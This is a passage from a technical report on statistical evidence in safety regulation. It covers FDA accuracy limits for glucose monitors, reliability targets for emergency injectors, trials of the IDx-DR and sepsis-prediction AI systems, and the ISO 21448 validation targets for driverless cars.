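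After approval, the manufacturer has to record data in service and compare them with limits set in advance, to check that performance isn't declining and that real conditions still match the design domain. For example, a runway detector tested mostly in summer could make errors more often in its first winter than it did in testing, and the recordings would help the manufacturer find out why.

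## Glucose monitors and emergency injectors: accuracy and reliability with stated confidence

EASA is still working out how much weight to give a measured error rate, but the FDA has cleared glucose monitors based on their measured accuracy since 2018. A continuous glucose monitor has a small sensor under the skin that estimates blood sugar every few minutes. People with diabetes use the readings to decide how much insulin to take, and some monitors also send the readings to an automatic insulin pump. A reading that is too high can lead someone to take insulin they don't need, which can be fatal, and a reading that is too low can lead them to skip a necessary dose.

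### Accuracy limits in US law

The limits are in section 862.1355 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), the agency first set them in March 2018, when it classified Dexcom's G6 monitor. Other makers can now use a quicker route to market if their monitors meet the same limits. A monitor that misses them falls into the FDA's highest risk class, which normally requires a more demanding approval process.

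Each of the main accuracy limits for glucose monitors requires the maker to show, with 95 percent confidence, that more than a set share of readings are close to the laboratory value. In a clinical study, the maker compares the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. For low readings, those under 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the maker calculates the share within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value. The lower one-sided 95 percent confidence bound on that share must exceed 85 percent. Across the monitor's whole range, the same confidence bound on the share within 20 percent of the laboratory value must exceed 87 percent.

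Because the limit applies to the bound, a small study makes the limit harder for the manufacturer to meet. If 90 of 100 independent readings are within 20 percent, the bound is about 85 percent and the monitor fails. The monitor might be accurate enough, but the study is too small to show it.

### Limits for the most dangerous errors

The limit for the whole range is a claim about marginal coverage, like the guarantee that conformal prediction gives for an AI model's outputs, so it can hide poor accuracy in one part of the range. Suppose 5 percent of readings are under 70 mg/dL and half of those are more than 20 percent off, while 92 percent of the other readings are within 20 percent. Overall, 89.9 percent of readings are still within 20 percent, enough to pass in a large study, although the monitor is least accurate when the user may be in most danger. The separate limit for low readings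 would catch this, and readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL and readings above 180 mg/dL also have their own limits.

The regulation also sets wider outer limits to restrict the size of the errors in the other 15 percent of low readings, and it does the same for higher readings. The lower bound on the share of low readings within 40 mg/dL of the laboratory value must exceed 98 percent, and the lower bound on the share of higher readings within 40 percent of it must exceed 99 percent. These limits still allow large errors, since a reading of 100 mg/dL meets the outer limit if the laboratory value is anywhere from about 71 to 167. A monitor that takes a reading every minute could exceed the outer limit 14 times a day and still be within it 99 percent of the time.

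Some errors are so dangerous that the regulation allows none in the study. When the monitor reads under 70, no laboratory value may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, no laboratory value may be under 70. Someone who trusted such a reading might eat sugar when they needed insulin, or take insulin when they needed sugar. The regulation also allows no more than 1 percent of readings to show glucose rising when it is actually falling fast, or the reverse.

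If a study finds no reversals in 2,550 low readings, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper limit of 1 in 850 on the reversal rate, even if the readings are independent. The ban is also easier for small studies to pass. If 1 low reading in 10,000 is a reversal, a study with 2,550 low readings has a 77 percent chance of passing, compared with 98 percent for a study with 250.

### Many readings from the same patient

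The confidence bound depends on how many independent readings the study contains. If a share p of n independent readings is within the limit, the lower one-sided 95 percent bound is approximately

p − 1.645 × √[p(1 − p) / n].

With 1,000 readings and 90 percent of them within 20 percent, the bound is about 88.4 percent and the monitor passes. But studies take many readings from each patient, and those readings tend to be right or wrong together because they share a sensor and a body. This clustering also affected the runway images from a single flight.

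Statisticians measure it with a correlation, ρ. At 0, two readings from one patient are no more alike than readings from different patients. At 1, a patient's readings are either all within the limit or all outside it. If each patient gives m readings, the effective sample size is

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the 1,000 readings come from 50 patients with 20 readings each, and the correlation is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. The study then contains as much information as 208 independent readings. The bound falls to about 86.6 percent, so the monitor fails with the same 90 percent result.

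Taking more readings from these 50 patients would not help enough, because the effective sample could never exceed 50 ÷ 0.2, or 250, and passing with a 90 percent result takes about 271. Recruiting 16 more patients would be enough. An AI developer who tests a model on 20 questions from each of 50 users faces the same problem and can gain more from adding users than from adding questions.

The regulation doesn't specify how to calculate the bound. A regulator who borrowed this kind of limit for AI would need to require a method that accounts for clustering, or a developer could pass by counting related cases as independent.

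### Results for one monitor

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for a ten-day version of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 2 contains 13,334 comparisons from 144 adults and 4,359 from 106 children aged 6 to 17. The table gives the lower confidence bounds.

| Readings and permitted error | Adult limit | Adults | Children 6–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 mg/dL, within 15 mg/dL | 85% | 85.9% | 77.6% |
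| Under 70 mg/dL, within 40 mg/dL | 98% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL, within 15% | 70% | 72.9% | 74.2% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL, within 40% | 99% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Over 180 mg/dL, within 15% | 80% | 90.3% | 88.0% |
| Over 180 mg/dL, within 40% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Whole range, within 20% | 87% | 88.7% | 88.2% |

The monitor passed every adult limit, some only narrowly. For adult readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL, a second table in the review puts the share within 40 percent at 99.1 percent instead of 99.6 percent. With 5,340 readings, 99.1 percent would give a lower bound of about 98.9 percent, just below the limit, even if all the readings were independent.

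Clustering made a large difference. Across the whole range, 90.2 percent of adult readings were within 20 percent. The lower bound on that share would have been 89.8 percent if all 13,334 readings had been independent. The reported bound was 88.7 percent, which is what roughly 1,000 independent readings would give.

The children's results would have missed three of the adult limits, although their bound for the whole range was almost as high as the adults'. The regulation sets no numerical limits for children. It requires data showing "similar accuracy" to adults, or a reason why such data are unnecessary, and lets the FDA decide what is acceptable. The study also included only eight children aged 4 and 5, and compared their readings with a home glucose meter instead of a laboratory device. This flexibility is reasonable when data from children are hard to collect, but it gives a weaker guarantee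 to a group that may be at higher risk.

The accuracy limits also don't directly cap missed alarms. With the low-glucose alarm set at 60 mg/dL, the monitor missed 18.6 percent of adults' low-glucose events, and 27.5 percent of its alarms were false. The regulation requires manufacturers to state these rates on the label but sets no maximum for them.

The study does not cover some of the remaining risk. The FDA did not clear this monitor for people who are pregnant, on dialysis or critically ill, because its accuracy for them was unknown. The label also warns that taking more than 500 mg of vitamin C a day can raise the readings and hide dangerously low glucose. These restrictions narrow the operational profile to match the evidence, but they work only if users follow them.

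### Changes after the study

Manufacturers don't always have to repeat the accuracy study when they change a monitor. For a new phone app that displays readings from the Libre 2 and Libre 3, the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* relied on the accuracy data from earlier clearances, because the app did not affect the sensors' performance. For design changes to the Libre 3, Abbott ran a confirmatory study with 100 people, according to Innolitics' *FreeStyle Libre 3 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*, which reproduces the clearance documents. It is sensible to require new evidence only when a change could affect accuracy. But regulators can do this only if they know which changes could, and that is much easier to judge for a change to a display than for a change to a neural network's weights.

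A product can also change unintentionally. In November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that gave falsely low readings, sometimes over long periods. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. The problem did not affect the Libre 2.

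Abbott's recall involved about 3 million glucose sensors, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* (2025). The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Recall Alert* (2026) reported that Abbott traced the fault to one of several production lines. The Libre 3's three clearance studies had 385 participants in total, but even a much larger study could not have measured a production fault that arose later.

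The regulation requires manufacturing and release checks to ensure that the sensors on sale meet the accuracy specifications. A clinical study of earlier sensors can't replace these checks, which need their own samples. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that affects 1 percent of a batch, a manufacturer has to test 299 sensors from that batch.

### A reliability target for emergency injectors

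Emergency injectors deliver drugs for conditions such as severe allergic reactions, opioid overdoses and dangerously low blood sugar. The user may have only one injector and one chance to use it, and can't test it first. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020) therefore recommends "successful injection reliability of 99.999% with a 95% level of confidence".

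The FDA chose a maximum failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which recent applications had shown manufacturers could achieve. It expected a rate of about 1 in 10,000 to harm too many patients and lead to recalls. Requiring less than 1 in a million could delay products or cause shortages, leaving patients without the drug. This limit takes account of what manufacturers can build and demonstrate, unlike the aircraft limit, which came from the accident record. The FDA may accept a different target where there is an urgent unmet medical need.

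The document is not binding, and the FDA's *Combination Products Guidance Documents*, a list with entries up to November 2025, still marks it as a draft. The FDA's *OCMO Guidance Agenda* lists it for later years, not among the priorities for 2026. Manufacturers still can't safely ignore it, because the FDA has asked some of them to meet the target, even for injectors already on sale, according to ONdrugDelivery's *Understanding Your Process Reliability*.

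### Replacing 300,000 test firings

Testing the target directly would take 299,572 firings without a failure, and each firing uses up an injector. Testing both new and aged injectors this way would take about 600,000. The FDA's draft instead recommends a fault tree that traces a failed injection to causes such as a cap that won't come off or a needle that doesn't extend far enough.

An injector has few backups, unlike an aircraft with two control channels, so most of the probabilities in its fault tree are added together. If any one of ten faults can stop the injection, each must be as rare as 1 in a million to keep the total at 1 in 100,000.

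Manufacturers can support such low probabilities with small samples by measuring each part instead of recording only whether it passes. The draft recommends a statistical tolerance interval, a range that contains a stated share of all units with a stated confidence. For a measurement with an upper limit, such as the force needed to start the injection, the test is

average + k × standard deviation ≤ limit.

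The factor k depends on the sample size, the share of injectors that must meet the limit, and the confidence level. For a sample of 60, a required share of 99.999 percent and 95 percent confidence, k is about 5.1 if the measurements follow a bell curve. If the injector must fire at no more than 30 newtons, and the 60 tested average 20 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the average plus k standard deviations is 27.7 newtons, so the design passes. If the allowed probability of failure is tightened to 1 in a million, k rises only to about 5.6 and the design still passes. A zero-failure test would need ten times as many firings for the same change.

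The small sample is enough only if the measurements follow a bell curve, and 60 measurements can't show whether they still do five standard deviations from the average. Suppose 1 injector in 10,000 has a badly fitted spring and won't fire. A sample of 60 has a 99.4 percent chance of containing none, so the calculation would pass a product that fails ten times as often as the target allows. Adding the results also requires care, because if each of ten independent bounds has 95 percent confidence, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 60 percent.

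The draft therefore also recommends firing finished injectors after exposing them to conditions such as ageing, shipping, vibration, drops and extreme temperatures. The tolerance method also sets the size of this test, so it can be far smaller than 300,000. The test is mainly useful for finding causes of failure that the fault tree left out. The manufacturer should trace every failure to its cause, correct the fault tree if necessary and possibly repeat the test.

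The 99.999 percent reliability target covers only the device, and the FDA addresses user mistakes in separate guidance. If 1 user in 100 held the injector the wrong way round, user error would cause 1,000 times as many failed injections as the target allows from device failures.

### Failures in use

ONdrugDelivery attributes the FDA's stricter expectations to publicised recalls of autoinjectors that had failed in use. Ordinary tests can easily miss rare faults. A design that fails once in 10,000 firings has a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 test firings without a failure. If patients used 500,000 of these injectors, about 50 injections would fail.

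In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to keep collecting evidence after approval. They should test samples from every production lot, set limits on how many parts or injectors can fail inspection before they investigate, and decide when to open or scan an injector that a customer has complained about. If they find a new cause of failure during an investigation, they should add it to the reliability analysis. They should also update the analysis when a change to the design or manufacturing process affects a part of the fault tree.

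## Diagnostic AI: sensitivity and specificity against goals set in advance

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It had missed about one in eight of the patients with the disease it was looking for, whereas the FDA wants emergency injectors to fail no more than once in 100,000 uses. The evidence for IDx-DR came mainly from a trial with performance goals that its maker had discussed with the FDA beforehand.

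### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. A regulator needs goals for both, because a test that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100 percent.

A patient can't tell from sensitivity and specificity alone how likely a result is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the same share for negative results. Both also depend on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease. Suppose clinics give 10,000 people a test with a sensitivity of 87 percent and a specificity of 90 percent.

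| Prevalence | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 2,088 | 312 | 760 | 73% | 95.6% |
| 5% | 435 | 65 | 950 | 31% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 87 | 13 | 990 | 8% | 99.9% |

The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in all three rows, but a positive result is right about three times in four in the first row and one time in twelve in the last. The last row's negative predictive value of 99.9 percent is only 0.9 percentage points higher than a test would score at that prevalence by clearing everyone.

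### The IDx-DR trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. None had previously been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. The developer, IDx, funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

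Staff at each practice, who had never photographed eyes, took the pictures for IDx-DR after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scanned the retina's thickness. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these photographs by majority vote without seeing IDx-DR's output. The trial treated their grades as the correct diagnosis, or reference standard. Patients counted as having the disease if it was more than mild in at least one eye, the point at which guidelines recommend more than a yearly check.

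For 819 patients, the trial produced both a reference diagnosis and a result from IDx-DR.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Main estimate | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Value to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Goal | 85% | 82.5% |

Partway through, the team began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. The team corrected its main estimate of specificity for this but not its estimate of sensitivity, even though 101 of the 198 cases came from these patients. If their disease was more advanced and so easier to see, sensitivity could be lower in an ordinary clinic.

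Another 73 patients completed the trial without a usable comparison, 40 of them because the reading centre had no complete grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which IDx-DR was wrong about all 40, and the sensitivity fell to 80.7 percent, with a lower bound of 76.7 percent.

IDx-DR rejected the images of the other 33 as too poor to analyze, and 10 of those patients had the disease. If these 10 count as missed, the observed sensitivity is 83 percent. But the label's instructions are to retest or refer anyone without a result. If all 33 are referred to a specialist, sensitivity rises to 88 percent, while specificity falls to 86 percent because 23 of them don't have the disease. A developer could improve a system's apparent accuracy by having it reject difficult cases, so a sensitivity figure should always come with the rejection rate.

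### Which hypotheses the trial tested

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the sensitivity of 87.2 percent exceeded the goal of 85 percent. That figure is an estimate, and the lower end of its confidence interval is 81.8 percent, so the trial didn't show with 95 percent confidence that the true sensitivity is above 85 percent.

To succeed, the trial had to reject two null hypotheses, that sensitivity was below 75 percent and that specificity was below 77.5 percent, each with at most a 2.5 percent chance of doing so wrongly. It was not designed to demonstrate 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity. Those figures were the alternative hypotheses, the performance that the planners assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed.

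With 198 cases, an observed sensitivity of about 81 percent would have been enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75 percent or lower. It would have taken about 890 cases for an observed sensitivity of 87.2 percent to rule out a true sensitivity below 85 percent. The distinction made no difference for specificity, because even the lower confidence bound was well above the goal.

The regulation on glucose monitors avoids this confusion by applying each limit to the confidence bound. A certificate for an AI system should do the same, or at least state which value the test ruled out. "Met its 85 percent goal" and "showed a sensitivity above 75 percent" describe the same trial, but most readers would read the first as a much stronger claim.

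### Why the FDA accepted error rates above 10 percent

IDx-DR missed 12.6 percent of the patients with the disease and wrongly flagged 10.5 percent of those without it. The FDA's reasons for accepting these rates, given in its review (reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*), depend heavily on how clinics use the system.

The authorisation covers only one model of camera and only adults who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. A positive result leads to an examination by an eye specialist, not directly to treatment. Since people with diabetes should have such an examination every year anyway, the FDA saw little risk in a false alarm.

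A missed case is more serious because it can delay treatment. The FDA reasoned that the disease progresses slowly, so later screenings give further chances to find it. Two yearly screenings would both miss a case only 1.6 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but they probably aren't. In a separate study, operators put 24 patients through the whole procedure ten times each, and 23 of the patients got the same output every time. If IDx-DR misses a case, repeating the test the next day would probably miss it too.

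Repeat screening therefore helps mainly because the disease becomes easier to see as it advances. IDx-DR found all 16 patients with the most advanced form, but that result is still consistent with missing up to 17 percent of such cases.

Existing care also set a low baseline. Abràmoff and colleagues write that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. They cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases. Those doctors examined different patients, so these figures are weak evidence that IDx-DR is better than a specialist. The comparison with no examination is more convincing.

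The FDA also required a hazard analysis of the software, operator training, tests of whether staff could use the system, and a label giving the results with confidence intervals. Its rule for this type of device forbids treating several samples from one patient as independent without justification. An AI system that acted on its own diagnosis would need much lower error rates, because no specialist would catch its false alarms.

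The trial was too small to support separate claims for every group. It found no significant difference in accuracy by race, but only 12 of the 819 patients were Asian. At the average prevalence, about three of them would have had the disease, far too few to estimate sensitivity in that group.

### Changes approved in advance

IDx-DR's authorisation included a protocol for deciding which software changes were large enough to need a new submission, and version 2.3 needed one in 2022. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the maker tested it on data from the original trial and reported a sensitivity of 87.7 percent and a specificity of 90.1 percent. This avoided collecting cases again from zero, but reused data make a weaker test, as with the recorded runway images.

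For a larger change, the company collected new data. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of a handheld-camera version at eight practices. The handheld camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a narrower view.

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get FDA approval for future changes when it first applies, so that it can make them later without a new submission for each. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The guidance, final since August 2025, also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

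The value of such a plan depends on its tests. Suppose a plan allows any update whose sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points below the previous version's. Five updates could then lower sensitivity from 87 to 77 percent without breaking the plan. A fixed minimum sensitivity prevents this decline, provided the maker tests each version on enough new patients.

### What the FDA regulates in 2026

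Software needs none of this evidence if it isn't legally a medical device. US law exempts some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026 but kept many of its earlier policies, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

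To qualify, software must work from ordinary medical information rather than images or continuous signals. It must also support a clinician's judgement without replacing it, and let the clinician check the basis for its recommendations. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would enforce them if the same software predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours. Time-critical alarms for sepsis also remain devices, according to the CITI Program, a research training organisation.

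The position on generative AI is less clear. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, and the law firm Frier Levitt adds that it doesn't directly address medical chatbots or tools that write clinical notes. The guidance does treat software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, which could cover a chatbot that suggests treatments. Testing such a chatbot would also be harder than testing IDx-DR, because evaluators would have to decide which free-text answers count as a positive result before they could calculate its sensitivity.

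### The Epic sepsis model at new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were using early sepsis detection tools without FDA review, although the agency had made clear in 2022 that it considers software that produces such risk scores a medical device.

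Epic described the model's accuracy by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three outside evaluations in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and got 0.65. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

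One of these evaluations, from 2021, covered 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold in the study, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. MedTech Dive misread the AUROC as meaning that the model predicted sepsis correctly 63 percent of the time.

Several differences help explain the gap between Epic's results and the outside ones:

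- **The definition of sepsis.** Epic identified cases from billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers called that definition imprecise but said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.
- **The timing of predictions.** The model looks accurate if the evaluation includes predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, as University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains. By then, clinicians already suspected it.
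- **The patients.** A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Performance doesn't always drop this much. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's model for predicting when patients will deteriorate had a combined AUROC of 0.79 in outside evaluations, compared with 0.80 at Epic's own sites. For Epic's end-of-life model, the figure fell from 0.89 to 0.76. A regulator therefore can't estimate performance at new hospitals by subtracting a standard amount from the developer's result.

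Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had retrained it, and it outperformed the first version at all four. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 percent of the cases they analysed.

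| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital couldn't safely copy another's. The last column shows patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage. If these patients count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60 to 42 percent.

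Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. Estimating a sensitivity of about 60 percent to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 370 cases. A large hospital like MetroHealth would collect that many in two and a half months, but a small one might need years.

### A sepsis device that missed its goal

In April 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health that monitors all adult patients in a hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The company had set goals in advance that required the lower confidence bounds on both sensitivity and specificity to exceed 80 percent.

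The study covered 7,732 hospital visits at four hospitals. Specificity was 89.5 percent, well above the goal. The device caught 185 of 233 sepsis cases, or 79.4 percent, with a lower bound of 74.2 percent. With that many cases, it would have needed to catch about 85 percent to pass.

The FDA cleared the device anyway, based on the "totality" of its performance, including the accuracy of individual alerts, only 11.7 percent of which were correct. The clearance summary points out that sepsis was rarer in this study, at about 3 percent of visits, than among the patients for whom the FDA had authorised an earlier device, all of whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Low prevalence is a good explanation for why so few alerts were correct, but it doesn't by itself explain the missed sensitivity goal, although sepsis may be harder to detect in patients whom nobody suspects of having it.

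The definition of success was also generous for an early-warning device. An alert counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the start of sepsis, so the 79.4 percent doesn't show how often the device warned doctors in advance. Bayesian Health has a plan to monitor the device's accuracy in use and investigate any decline. That monitoring could show how often the warnings come in advance if the company records when each alert came.

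## Driverless cars before release: SOTIF validation targets and type-approval rules

Bayesian Health could count 233 sepsis cases in its study, but the maker of a driverless car hopes to see no deaths during testing, so it has to show in some other way that deaths will be rare. Carmakers have an industry standard for this, ISO 21448, and regulators have written rules for approving the vehicles. The EU's rules include a suggested limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers don't have to use it.

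### Harm without a broken part

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) deals with SOTIF, which concerns hazards that arise when a vehicle function performs inadequately even though nothing has broken. For example, a working camera may fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard covers functions that rely on complex sensors and software to interpret the vehicle's surroundings, from automatic emergency braking to fully driverless operation, and it includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. Cyberattacks are outside its scope, as are faults in electronics and software, which a separate standard, ISO 26262, covers.

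Developers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The sensors of a driverless car behind the truck detect the ice poorly, so the car follows at its normal distance, and then the ice slides off.

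The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car copes, and the developer knows it | Area 2: the developer knows of the danger |
| Unknown | Area 4: the car would cope, but nobody has checked | Area 3: nobody has yet found the danger |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. A developer can make a known danger harmless by improving the car or restricting where it drives. To find unknown dangers, the standard recommends driving in real traffic and running long-term tests with a fleet. The developer then evaluates the remaining risk in both areas, writes an argument for releasing the car, and monitors the car in use.

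Area 3 is the hardest to deal with. Nobody can list the scenarios in it, so nobody can show from the design that the car will handle them.

### From an acceptance criterion to hours of driving

The developer first sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. The standard lists several principles for choosing one. One is that the new system should be at least as safe as existing ones, and another is that it should prevent more harm than it causes. The validation target is the amount of testing needed to show that the car meets the criterion.

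If the limit is 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour, the rule of three gives a target of 30 million hours (3 ÷ 10⁻⁷) without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that the cars meet it. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 34 years to reach that target.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they match that rate. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to do this. Reported injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same calculation for them gives only 3.9 million miles.

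The two targets differ mainly because they are based on different limits. At 25 miles an hour, 30 million hours is 750 million miles, so the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour is 2.7 times as strict as the American death rate. A limit per hour is easier for slow vehicles to meet, just as a limit per flight hour is easier for long flights. For example, a shuttle averaging 9 miles an hour could have the American death rate per mile and still meet the hourly limit.

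The target also depends on statistical choices unrelated to the car. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, point out that ISO 21448 requires no particular confidence level and uses 67 percent in its example. At that level, the target falls from 30 million hours to 11 million, and a car exactly at the limit would pass one time in three. Using Bayesian statistics with a common prior called Jeffreys' prior, a developer would need 19 million hours for 95 percent. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself justify less testing. A regulator who sets only the acceptance criterion therefore leaves much of the testing requirement undecided.

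Some targets are far beyond what any test programme could reach. Madala, Erdos and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance*, mention targets of 10 trillion miles, roughly three years of all driving in the United States. They want criteria to reflect factors such as where a vehicle operates and how far it travels, and they question whether statistics from 276 million vehicles suit a fleet of 100. A small fleet will cause fewer deaths in total, but a pedestrian crossing in front of one of its cars faces the same danger as if the fleet were large. The lower total is therefore a better reason to start with few cars than to accept a higher death rate.

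### Dividing the risk into parts

ISO 21448 suggests reducing the target by decomposition, which means testing for something more common than deaths and calculating the risk of death from it. In its example, an emergency braking system brakes for no reason and another vehicle may run into the car from behind. The acceptable rate of false braking is

R = A ÷ (P₁ × P₂ × P₃),

where A is the acceptance criterion. P₁ is the probability of exposure, meaning that a vehicle is close enough behind to be in danger. P₂ is the probability that the people involved can't control the situation, and P₃ the probability that the resulting harm is as severe as the criterion specifies.

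Suppose a vehicle is close behind in 1 of 10 false brakings, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 1 of 10 of those cases, and 1 collision in 100 is fatal. Then 1 false braking in 10,000 causes a death. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour therefore allows at most one false braking every 1,000 hours, and 3,000 hours of driving without any would support the claim that the rate is within that limit. A hundred cars could drive those hours in 30 hours.

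This calculation assigns the whole allowance for deaths to false braking. If 100 kinds of dangerous behaviour share the allowance equally, as the British authority assumed for aircraft failures, the target for false braking rises to 300,000 hours. The same driving can test for the other behaviours, so the saving is still large.

Developers can also derive a target from how often a triggering condition occurs. Suppose a car is allowed to miss a crossing pedestrian no more than once in a million hours, and someone crosses in front of it every ten hours on average. It can miss at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 crossings to show. Those crossings would take 3 million hours on ordinary roads, as long as testing the hourly rate directly, but only 5,000 hours on a test track that stages one a minute. The staged pedestrians must be as hard to detect as real ones, including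 those in dark clothes on a wet night.

The developer also has to estimate how often people cross, and that estimate is also uncertain. The standard's method adds the permitted chances of error, so two estimates with 97.5 percent confidence each support a combined claim with at least 95 percent confidence.

Another method relies on redundancy, as with an aircraft's two control channels. If a car misses an obstacle only when its camera and radar both miss it, each sensor needs less testing, but heavy snow can make both fail at once. Betschinske and colleagues add that a fully independent second channel is usually too expensive for a function as complex as emergency braking.

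### What the decomposition assumes

Errors in the probabilities multiply. If each of the three probabilities for false braking is really three times as high as the developer assumed, false braking causes 27 times as many deaths as the developer estimated. The standard's example treats the probabilities as known from field data, without a confidence bound on any of them.

Putze and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, find three mistakes in the formula:

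- **It leaves out conditions.** The chance that a collision is fatal depends on what caused it. If a car brakes falsely mainly under motorway bridges, the vehicles behind are travelling fast, and an average taken over all roads is too low.
- **It covers only one cause.** Falling ice can injure passengers because the car followed too closely or because it swerved badly. The developer has to add these risks, or each one could use up the whole allowance.
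- **It treats exposure as independent of the car.** A system that prefers motorways meets more trucks than one that avoids them. Figures from human drivers or an older system may therefore not apply.

They propose adding up the risk from every combination of triggering condition, dangerous behaviour and dangerous event. For each combination, the developer multiplies the probability of the trigger by the probabilities that the behaviour, the event and the harm follow. The sum is an upper limit on the risk only if harm never comes from a combination the developer has failed to identify, so the calculation leaves out Area 3.

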